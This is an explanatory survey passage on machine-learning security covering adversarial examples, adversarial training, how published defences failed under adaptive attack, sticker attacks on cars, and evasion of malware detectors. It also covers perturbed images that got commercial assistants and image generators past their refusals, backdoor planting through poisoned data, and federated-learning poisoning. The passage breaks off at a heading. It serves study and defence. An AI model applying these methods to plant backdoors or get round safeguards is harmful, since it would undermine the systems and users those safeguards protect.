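# Security of machine-learning systems from model to application: attacks on neural networks, compilers, hardware, networks and software

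## The parts of a deployed neural network and where attackers stand

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers learned from data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Neural networks sort images, filter spam, detect malware and, as language models, write text and operate other programs. Machine-learning security studies how people can deliberately make these systems fail and how to prevent it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, limits the field to attacks on the statistical side of the technology, such as manipulated training data or misleading inputs, and leaves attacks on the underlying computers to ordinary cybersecurity. The two are hard to separate in practice, because many people and several pieces of software handle a network before it produces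 an output, and each of them can change what it does.

Suppose a company wants an email assistant for its staff. It downloads an open-weight language model (one whose developer publishes the learned numbers for anyone to use) and tests it. Its engineers then compile and compress the model to make it run faster, and serve it from rented GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, which other customers also use. Finally, they build an application that reads the staff's mail and drafts replies. The company tested the model before most of these steps, but the staff use the system that results from all of them. Much of the system's security depends on whether the result of a check at one step still holds after the next.

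### What the downloaded file computes

Most of the file consists of weights, the numbers that the network learned in training. The smallest working part of a network, a unit, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with one more learned number (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5 receives the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The sum is

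0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.87,

and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns 0.87 into 0.70. A simpler and very common activation function, the ReLU, leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero.

A layer is a row of units that all work on the same inputs, and a network is a stack of layers, each fed by the one below. The last layer produces the logits, one raw score for each possible answer. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. The logits 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 give the fifth answer a probability of 0.74 and the next most likely answer 0.10. Since the largest logit normally decides the output, an attacker who wants a wrong answer only has to make another logit the largest.

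Training sets the weights. The training program compares the network's output with the right answer, expresses the error as a single number, and calculates how quickly that number would change as each weight increased. These rates together are called the gradient. The program computes the gradient from the last layer back to the first, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process many times.

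The same arithmetic works on inputs, and attackers can use it. In the unit above, adding 0.1 to the third input raises the output by about 0.02, while adding 0.1 to the first raises it by only 0.004 because the first input's weight is much smaller. Anyone who holds the weights of an image classifier can make this calculation for every pixel at once and find the small change to the picture that moves the output most. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that the network gets it wrong.

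### One token at a time

A language model is a network whose possible answers are the tokens that could come next in a text. A token is a word or part of a word. In an example from the 2026 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This loop produces all of the email assistant's output, including any command to send a message.

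In every layer, a transformer (the design behind most current language models) computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens to calculate how much weight to give each one, then combines their values using those weights. The earlier keys and values stay the same as the text grows, so the server computes them once and stores them in GPU memory, in the key-value cache, instead of recomputing them for each new token.

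It is large. By the formula in *Stream2LLM* (2026), its size is

2 × layers × tokens × numbers per key × bytes per number,

where the 2 accounts for one key and one value. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, has 32 layers and 1,024 numbers per key, at two bytes each. That comes to 128 KB per token, or about 4 GB for a single request of 32,000 tokens. The much larger Llama-3.1-405B needs about 500 KB per token, according to *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026).

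Operators can save money by reusing earlier computation. When a new prompt matches one in the cache, the server can skip the initial processing, which cuts the cost per token by up to about 90%, according to *Tutti* (2026). But the cache is computed from customers' prompts, so if the server shares it between customers, one customer's waiting time depends on another's text.

### From download to assistant

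The first step begins well before the company is involved. A publisher collects text from many authors, trains on it, and releases a package with the weights, a tokenizer (the part that cuts text into tokens), configuration files and sometimes program code. The company controls none of this, but it can verify the package's signature and open the package in a sandbox, a closed-off environment. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, recommend both measures to protect against tampered weights, unsafe code and manipulated tokenizers. A valid signature shows who released the package and that nobody has altered it since. It does not reveal whether the publisher or a contributor of training data had already planted a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, the trigger.

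Next the company tests the model. This is one of the few stages its own engineers fully control. Suppose they run the model in its original framework, one operation after another (eager execution), with the weights at full precision. They measure accuracy, check whether the model refuses harmful requests, and perhaps try a list of known triggers. Their results apply to the model run this way.

The engineers then convert the model for deployment. A deep learning compiler turns the model description into fast code for a particular GPU, and quantization rounds the weights to store them with fewer bits. The converted model should behave like the one that passed the tests, although its arithmetic differs slightly and the compiler was written by people the engineers don't know. Suppose the engineers now measure speed, rerun one accuracy benchmark and move on. This would not be unusually careless.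 In the pipeline that Vassilev and colleagues draw for companies adopting language models, the only evaluation step comes before the company optimises and deploys the model.

An inference server such as vLLM loads the compiled model, receives requests and sends tokens back over the network. The company configures the server, but the cloud operator owns the machine, and other customers may be running programs on it. Inference servers usually restrict who may connect and how many requests they may send, but some lack even these limits. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) includes examples of inference servers without authentication, which let outsiders use up GPU time or tamper with models, and configuration files that reveal access keys to anyone who requests them over the web.

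This company has more control than most. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies, describes language models as mainly a cloud product. The provider runs everything up to the interface, and private deployments are common chiefly in finance, healthcare and government. Customers of a cloud service cannot see whether the provider has compiled, rounded or replaced the model. The review cites a mid-2024 audit of nine providers that served Llama models. At 11 of 31 access points, the outputs followed a different distribution from those of the weights Meta had released. Results from testing Meta's published weights therefore cannot be assumed to apply to those 11 services, though the differences do not prove dishonesty, since quantization alone could explain some of them.

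The last part is the assistant itself. Its model receives the developers' standing instructions (the system prompt), an employee's request and the text of some emails. It produces drafts and tool calls, which are commands to other software, for example to search the mailbox or send a message. The developers choose the instructions and the permissions, and usually check those, but they do not choose the emails. Zhou and colleagues divide a service by five trust boundaries, places where parties with no reason to trust each other meet. The one at the model's input is the only one that current models have no means of enforcing, because the instructions, request and emails all arrive as tokens in the same sequence. A prompt injection is text that exploits this, written so that the model follows it as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack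 in which a database runs text from a web form as a command.

### What attackers want, where they stand and what they know

Security engineers sort the damage from attacks on ordinary software into a few categories. Winder, Jubinski and colleagues (2021) argued in *Odyssey*, a report from the US research organisation MITRE, that the same categories are enough for machine learning. An attack on integrity makes the system give a wrong output or one the attacker chose. Their examples include researchers who added strings to malware so that Cylance's learned detector let it through, and users of the blogging site Tumblr who added innocuous material to adult posts to get past an automatic filter. An attack on confidentiality extracts something private, such as the weights, the training data or, in the running example, the mailbox. An attack on availability slows the system down or stops it, for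 instance with inputs that take far more computation than others of the same size. For models that generate text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add the category of misuse, in which a user gets around the owner's restrictions to obtain harmful output.

What an attacker can attempt depends on where he or she stands. Six positions matter for the email assistant.

| Position | What the attacker controls or sees | What the attacker can attempt |
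|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Text or labels in the training set | Plant a backdoor before anyone downloads the model |
| Model publisher | The weights and any code in the package | Hide behaviour that tests miss; run code on the company's machines |
| User | Own requests and the answers to them | Extract the system prompt or other data, get around restrictions, tie up the GPUs |
| Other tenant | Programs on the same machine or, in a public service, requests to the same server | Infer other people's prompts from timing; disturb shared memory |
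| Network observer | Sizes and timing of encrypted packets | Guess what the answers are about |
| Author of a document | An email or web page that enters the model's input | Redirect the assistant; have it send private text elsewhere |

The tenant and the observer both rely on side channels, which leak information through by-products of the computation such as its timing or the size of its messages. Zhou and colleagues group these two attackers into one class and count the provider itself as another. Attackers can also move from one position to another. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe one who starts as a user, plants text on a public web page, waits for an agent to retrieve it and uses the agent's reaction to gain further access.

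Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the weights and can calculate the gradient directly. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs, and so has to estimate the gradient, generally with many more queries, as Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*. Choosing an open-weight model gives outsiders some of the white-box attacker's advantage. An outsider may not know which model the assistant uses, but Zhou and colleagues report that a tool called LLMmap can tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges. The outsider can then download the same weights and prepare an attack at leisure, but still lacks the system prompt and the company's own compiled and rounded build, so the attack may not carry over. An attacker may also know which defences the company uses,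 and an attack designed around them is called an adaptive attack.

### From single models to whole systems

For most of the 2010s, researchers studied a much smaller system than this assistant. After a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to an image could change a network's answer, the standard set-up became a single model, usually for images, and an attacker who could change each input by no more than a small fixed distance. Researchers scored a defence by the share of test images that the model still classified correctly under such changes.

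Evtimov and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, objected to this set-up after attacking deployed systems with millions of users, with full access to their internals. They argued that most real attackers cannot make such tiny changes to the input, and that those who can need not stop there. The weaknesses they found were often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to reject an invalid input, later models processed data they were never meant to handle. Fixes came slowly because other software depended on the outputs of old model versions, which had to keep running alongside the new ones. Even with full access, attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, which suggests that defenders could cut off anyone who sends several bad inputs in a row.

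The paper names no products and gives no counts, so it cannot show how common these faults were. Its description of the literature was fair at the time but is now out of date. A year later, in *Building Secure and Reliable Deep Learning Systems from a Systems Security Perspective*, Hong (2021) still complained that most earlier work treated networks as "an isolated mathematical concept", and studied memory faults, leaks through shared hardware and inputs that slow a network down.

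Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies, published between 2020 and 2026, that examine models as parts of services. Some 44% of the studies concern whether the model follows its rules. That share is probably an underestimate, because the review only sampled the many studies on this topic. A combined 13% concern whether customers get the model they pay for, whether the service stays up at an affordable cost, and whether anyone can trace its outputs. Researchers tested defences on production services less than half as often as they tested attacks.

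## Inputs crafted to make a network err

The error that training reduces is called the loss, and an attacker who holds a finished network can raise it by changing the input. The attack needs no planted trigger, because an honestly trained network is vulnerable too. With x for the input, y for the right answer, θ for the weights and δ for the change, the attacker's problem is to

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i.

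The bound ε is a proxy for "too small for a person to notice". In image research, each colour value usually runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 8/255, so the attacker may change every value in the picture by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. This bound uses the max norm, which measures a change by its largest single component. The main alternative is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

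### One step, then many

Solving this problem exactly is impractical for a large network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the loss near x with a straight-line approximation:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ,

where gᵢ, one component of the gradient, is the rate at which the loss changes with input i. Each term contains only one δᵢ, so the attacker can choose the changes separately. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

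x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. With ε, the maximum change to each pixel, set to 0.25, it raised the error rate of a simple classifier of handwritten digits to 99.9%. A change of that size is large for a photograph, but people can still read the digits easily.

A linear score shows why such small changes add up. CIFAR-10, the standard set of small test photographs, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. Suppose a score multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have an average absolute value of 0.02. If every input moves by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by

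3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 1.9.

That shift in the score is enough to raise a sigmoid's output probability from 0.28 to 0.73. Random noise of the same size barely changes the score because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If the weights are all about equally large, a random choice of signs typically shifts the score by about 0.035, some 55 times less. A classifier can therefore handle grainy photographs well and still fail on inputs crafted this way.

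Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like this linear score. That explanation is incomplete, though it became popular, partly because the attack works so well. A ReLU network divides its input space into many regions and is exactly linear only within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the path from an image to its adversarial version and found that the network's output bends more often along that path than in a random direction.

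When the loss bends, one long step can miss the best spot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the allowed range back to its nearest edge. For example, if a colour value starts at 100, with a bound of 8 and a step size of 2, four upward steps bring it to 108, and the projection cancels a fifth step. If the gradient later changes sign, the value can come down again.

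Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. From this Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. If they are right, PGD can stand in for all such attacks when testing a network. Some later defences passed this test without being robust.

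### Attacks without the weights

A black-box attacker can't compute the target network's gradient, but can train or download a similar network, craft inputs that fool it, and send them to the target. This transfer attack works because different networks make many of the same mistakes, but it is usually weaker than a direct attack. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of images correctly under direct attack, and 64% when the images were crafted to fool another network.

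If a service returns its probabilities, an attacker can also use them to estimate the gradient, by slightly raising and then lowering each input value and measuring how the score changes. This takes two queries per value, or 6,144 for a single gradient on a CIFAR-10 image, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step. Square Attack works without estimating gradients. It changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. Dreadnode, a vendor of AI security-testing tools, recommends Square Attack for images in its documentation and describes gradient estimation as powerful but requiring many queries.

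When a service returns only a label, a decision-based attack can start from an image the network already gets wrong and move it towards the original, checking at each step that the label stays wrong. Hiding the probabilities means an attack needs more queries, but doesn't prevent it.

### Training on the attacks

The most durable defence has been to train on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as two nested problems:

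minimise over θ the average of [ maximise over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

For every batch of training images, the program first runs PGD to find a damaging change to each image. It then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images. With ten PGD steps, each update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried training with the one-step attack, which takes less computation. This training cut a digit classifier's error under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. A network trained against a weak attack may still fail against a stronger one, so Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD.

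Accuracy under attack has improved slowly since then. It is usually measured with RobustBench, a public leaderboard that reports accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with ε at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' 46% was the best result in 2017. The copy of the leaderboard in *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a 2020 entry at 60%, with 88% on unaltered images, and a 2021 entry at 66%. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their network still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). *VanillaBench* (2026) took 98 CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard, and none was newer than 2024. The best classifier still gets about one image in four wrong under attack, even though CIFAR-10 has only ten classes.

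More computing power will probably not close the gap between networks and people. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from their training runs and estimated that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs then in use. People scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because in roughly a tenth of cases the attack had made the original label wrong, so some of the networks' remaining failures are also due to wrong labels.

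The leaderboard score also covers only one kind of change. *Auto-ART* evaluated ten models from the leaderboard against attackers who could choose the most damaging of several distance measures, and found an average gap of 23.5 percentage points. A product team that reads "74% robust" needs to know which changes the figure covers.

### How defences failed under adaptive attack

Many other defences once looked better than adversarial training. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference, all of which claimed without proof to withstand white-box attackers. Seven owed their good results to spoiled gradients. Adversarial examples still existed close to each image, but the gradient no longer led to them.

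Some of the seven defences put a filter with no usable derivative, such as a denoising step, in front of the network. Athalye and colleagues ran the real filter in the forward pass but treated it in the backward pass as if it returned its input unchanged. This was nearly true, because a filter that altered pictures much would ruin them. Other defences transformed each input at random, which made the gradient from one run a poor guide to the next, so the attack averaged gradients over many random draws. A third group passed the input through a long optimisation loop, in which gradients vanish or explode, and the attack used a change of variables to avoid differentiating through the loop. These attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Four ended with an accuracy of 0%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which was among the nine defences, kept 47%.

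Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a spoiled gradient. One is a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack. Something must be wrong with the white-box attack, since the white-box attacker has strictly more information. Another is an attack that may change the image without limit and still doesn't always succeed. Researchers soon took the absence of these signs to mean that a defence didn't spoil the gradient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that the five signs miss some cases, particularly among defences that add random noise inside the network.

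Evaluation practice did improve. In 2017 almost no researchers tried an adaptive attack on their own defences, in 2018 about a third did, and by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report these counts in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They then picked thirteen recent defences from the main conferences and defeated every one. Most of the thirteen added no robustness. The researchers who proposed them had generally tested in good faith, but often reused an attack designed against a different defence.

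One of the thirteen defences replaced the ReLU with a function that keeps only the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input then activates a different set of units, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient is useless to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the loss over many slightly shifted copies of the input, which smoothed it enough to give a usable gradient. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences. They put most of their effort into finding the component each defence depended on and choosing a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success.

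This work led to two practices. The first is to use AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, as a standard minimum test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a combination of two versions of PGD that set their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so can expose a defence that only makes gradients uninformative. The second is to design a new attack for each new defence, since a defence can be tuned to pass a fixed set of attacks. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) includes a keystroke-by-keystroke record of one such attack on a newly published defence, which took two and a half hours from first reading the code.

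Adaptive attacks now look possible to automate, although Tramèr and colleagues insisted that they were not. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the papers and code of published defences and asked for working attacks. The best agent of early 2025 succeeded against 21% of 51 real implementations, while another broke 75% of a set of tidied-up teaching examples. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents wrote new white-box attack algorithms against language models, whose defences also face adaptive attackers. These algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents mostly recombined known ideas, as Tramèr and colleagues had.

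Carlini and colleagues started their benchmark from 211 defence papers with public code. After a few hours' work on each, they could get the code to run for only 46, so the other defences are hard to recheck.

### Proofs and coverage

A proof can cover a whole region around an input, including inputs that tests never tried (Shafique, Naseer and colleagues, 2021, *Robust Machine Learning Systems*). Randomized smoothing provides such a proof for large networks. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noisy copies of two nearby inputs have largely overlapping distributions, so the share of votes each answer gets can't differ by much between them.

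Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the exact limit in 2019. Let the winning answer have a probability of at least p_A under the noise, and the runner-up at most p_B. Then no change with a Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ at 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, R is about 0.64. The defender only estimates the two probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee comes with a small chosen chance of error, such as one in a thousand.

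This guarantee holds against every attack, including those not yet invented, but it is modest. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, well beyond the certified radius of 0.64, so this certificate would not cover the standard leaderboard attack. More noise widens the radius but makes the image harder to classify. On ImageNet, a set of photographs with a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5.

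A certificate shows that a network's answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the Shadow Attack, which makes changes larger than the certified radius that still look natural. The smoothed network can give the same wrong answer for the altered image and for images close to it, in which case the wrong answer is also certified. The proof also applies only to one fixed network, so if engineers round its weights afterwards, they have to count the votes again.

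Software engineers lack proofs for most programs and rely on coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. This measure is nearly useless for a neural network, because a single image usually runs every line. In 2017 Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana proposed neuron coverage as a substitute in DeepXplore, a testing tool for neural networks. Neuron coverage is the share of units whose output has exceeded a threshold for at least one test input.

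DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and starts from an input on which they agree. It then uses gradients to find changes to the input that both make one network disagree with the others and activate units that no earlier test had reached. When the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to label the new input, but the method can't find a mistake that all the networks share. It keeps the changes realistic by, for example, only altering the lighting of a road scene or covering part of it. DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks, including driving models that steered differently when the scene got darker.

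The idea of comparing networks has held up better than the coverage measure. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues tested neuron coverage by adding a term to existing attacks that increased coverage. The test sets with higher coverage exposed fewer faults, looked less natural and were skewed towards a few classes. The analogy with code is weak here because a line of code that no test has run may contain a bug, but a unit that has never been active has no such clear link to a wrong answer. An error may also come from a set of active units that the tests have already covered, with slightly different values.

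### Traffic signs and commercial cars

All these tests put altered inputs straight into a network, whereas in a car, a camera takes the picture and other software acts on the network's output. Researchers had used printed stickers to hide stop signs from academic detectors, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack on a commercial system. It wasn't clear how far such results applied to other cars.

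Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested four recent car models from popular brands. They rebuilt three published sticker attacks, prepared each against two public detectors, and drove past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on a car-park roof. Not every car recognised both signs, so there were 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, each run three times. The attack worked every time in two combinations, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, and never in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when attacks were transferred to other detectors.

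The published transfer rates poorly predicted which attacks would work on the cars. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one of the two successes came from an attack with a published rate of 18.9%.

Wang and colleagues found part of the explanation in the software around the detector. They showed a sign to each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars store a detected sign and its position until they have passed it.

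To hide a sign from an approaching car, a sticker must work every time the car tries to detect the sign. If the car gets five independent chances and the sticker has a 90% probability of working each time, it works on all five only 59% of the time. A fake sign needs only one false detection, so a poster that fools the detector 20% of the time has a 67% probability of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of some earlier hiding attacks in this way, success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even for attackers who knew the network's weights.

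Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on it, and the car that failed had memory. Most of the attacks probably never transferred to the cars' unknown networks. Wang and colleagues also ran few repetitions, in bright sun at 5 mph, and tested only attempts to hide signs. By their reasoning, fake signs are the more serious threat to these cars, but nobody has yet tested fake signs on a similar range of models.

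### Files and packets that must still work

Small changes that would leave a photograph recognizable may make a program crash. Malware detectors usually turn a file into a list of features, such as which system functions it calls, and classify the list. An attacker can use a gradient to find which features to change, but must then build a real file that has those features and still does its job. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) sets out this condition for Windows malware.

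Pierazzi and colleagues formalised the problem in 2020. The attacker may use only changes that are technically possible, the program must keep its behaviour and look plausible to an analyst, and the changes must survive any cleaning the defender does before classification. Code added for one feature also brings in others. These constraints rule out most of the changes a gradient-based attack might make, but Pierazzi and colleagues showed that an attacker can still satisfy them all. They cut working pieces of code out of harmless Android apps and transplanted them into malware, which then got past a well-known detector and a hardened version of it. Each app took a few minutes on average.

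Network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in traffic, seem harder to evade this way because their features depend on one another. An attacker who changes the number of packets, for example, also changes the total bytes and the duration. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders normally have neither the weights nor any way to query the detector. It considers simple changes made without knowledge of the model a more realistic threat. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier reviews for treating the detector as fixed. Operators retrain these models as traffic changes, so an attack prepared against an earlier version may fail.

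### Whether real attackers compute gradients

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argued that the approach has little to do with what criminals do. They found no incident involving adversarial examples in a public database of AI failures. A security company gave them about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 on which its phishing detector had been uncertain. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and those they examined closely used tricks that are decades old.

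They also cite Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers, some of which use machine learning. The first layers block anyone who sends many queries. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries and relied on its knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at the top security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money. Real attackers take the cheapest route, so defenders should plan for that.

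The economic argument is strong. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) supports it, noting that academics carried out many of the "real-world" attacks in the literature, with no sign that anyone else would want to. The phishing evidence is weaker than it looks, because the company supplied pages on which its detector was uncertain. A successful adversarial page would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so it would not have been among them. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" when addressing whether real attackers compute gradients.

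These methods can also defeat production systems. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examined Gmail's malware scanner, which uses a small network to identify each attachment's file type and then sends the file to a specialised detector. Changing 13 bytes fooled the file-type network in 90% of cases, so the malware went to the wrong detector. In response to Apruzzese and colleagues' objection, the study also considered an attacker who searches in the same way but with random changes instead of gradients. Google has since deployed a hardened version, and changing 50 bytes fools it only 20% of the time.

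These attacks have also become easier to carry out. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used plain projected gradient descent (PGD) on several public CLIP models, which turn pictures and captions into comparable lists of numbers. They altered each picture until its list resembled that of a target picture or phrase, in most tests changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. They then sent the altered pictures to commercial assistants whose weights they didn't have. When shown eight photographs of famous historical events altered to match the phrase "fake news", Gemini called the event fake in every trial, GPT-5.4 in 67.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5%. Four assistants failed to recognise the celebrity in 84% to 96% of 90 altered portraits, but named the person the attacker had chosen in only 22% to 54%. Image generators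 that had refused to redraw ten explicit pictures accepted 70% to 100% of the altered versions.

An old attack that mostly failed on cars thus worked on some of the most capable AI products of early 2026, plausibly because an uploaded file reaches the assistant almost exactly as the attacker made it, with no printer, sunlight or camera in between, and because one wrong answer is enough. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the reliable transfer to low-level visual features that different image models share. Attacks were harder on images containing a lot of text, because the assistants could still read the words, and some needed changes four times as large.

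## Poisoned training data and planted backdoors

Adversarial examples exploit errors that remain after normal training. In a backdoor attack, the attacker creates the error during training and chooses what will trigger it. Using the backdoor later requires no gradients or queries, and the trigger can be as simple as a sticky note.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, started this line of research with a user who pays someone else to train a network and then tests the returned weights on private images. A dishonest trainer has two goals. The network must do well on the user's test, and it must give the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present. As a training problem, this is to

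minimise over θ the average of [ L(θ, x, y) + λ · L(θ, T(x), t) ],

where L is the loss, T(x) is the input x with the trigger added, t is the answer the attacker wants and λ sets the weight of the second goal. Ordinary training software can solve this. The attacker copies some of the training images, adds the trigger to the copies, labels them t and mixes them in. The share of altered copies then does the job of λ.

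Gu and colleagues first trained networks to misread handwritten digits that had a single bright pixel in the corner, and tested all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false one. The backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of the images with the pixel, and the error rate on normal digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They then trained a detector of US traffic signs to read a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign. It did so for 90% of the altered test images, while its average accuracy on normal signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

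An accuracy test can't catch such a network, because the test images contain no trigger. Retraining didn't fully remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored network on clean images of Swedish signs, as a customer might. The new network got 74.9% of normal signs right but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. They had found groups of units that became active only when the trigger was present. Multiplying the weights leading into these units by 20 before handing over the network cut accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%. Accuracy on normal signs also dropped, to 68.3%, which a careful customer might notice.

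### Three routes into a model

A malicious trainer, or anyone who publishes a model for download, controls the data, the training settings and the final weights. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned checkpoints (saved weights) and poisoned datasets can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. A publisher can also keep a backdoor dormant until the customer compiles the model or rounds its weights. An attacker who had no part in the training can plant a backdoor by flipping bits in memory.

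An attacker who only supplies data has far less control. They can add examples, but they don't choose the network, the rest of the data or the training settings, and they can't edit the weights directly.

Federated learning gives attackers another way to plant a backdoor. Many machines, such as phones, each train a copy of a shared model on their own data and send back only the change in the weights. A server averages these updates and applies the result to the shared model. The server never sees the data, and each participant decides what to send. Because averaging divides each update by the number of participants, n, an attacker who wants to move the shared model by d can send n × d. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attacker selected for a single round could use this scaling to replace the shared model with a backdoored one.

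The main defence is robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a rule that extreme values can't move far. If 99 honest machines each send an increase of about 0.01 for a weight and an attacker sends 10, the average is about 0.11, but the median stays near 0.01. A trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values for each weight before averaging. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares whole updates and keeps the one closest to its nearest neighbours.

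All these rules assume that most participants are honest and that honest updates look alike. But people's phones hold very different data, so honest updates also differ a lot. Baruch and colleagues showed in 2019 that a group of attackers can keep their updates within this natural spread and still plant a backdoor. A rule strict enough to stop them would also reject updates from honest people with unusual data. Some systems also encrypt updates for privacy, so the server can recover only their sum and can't compare individual updates.

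### Getting poison into public data

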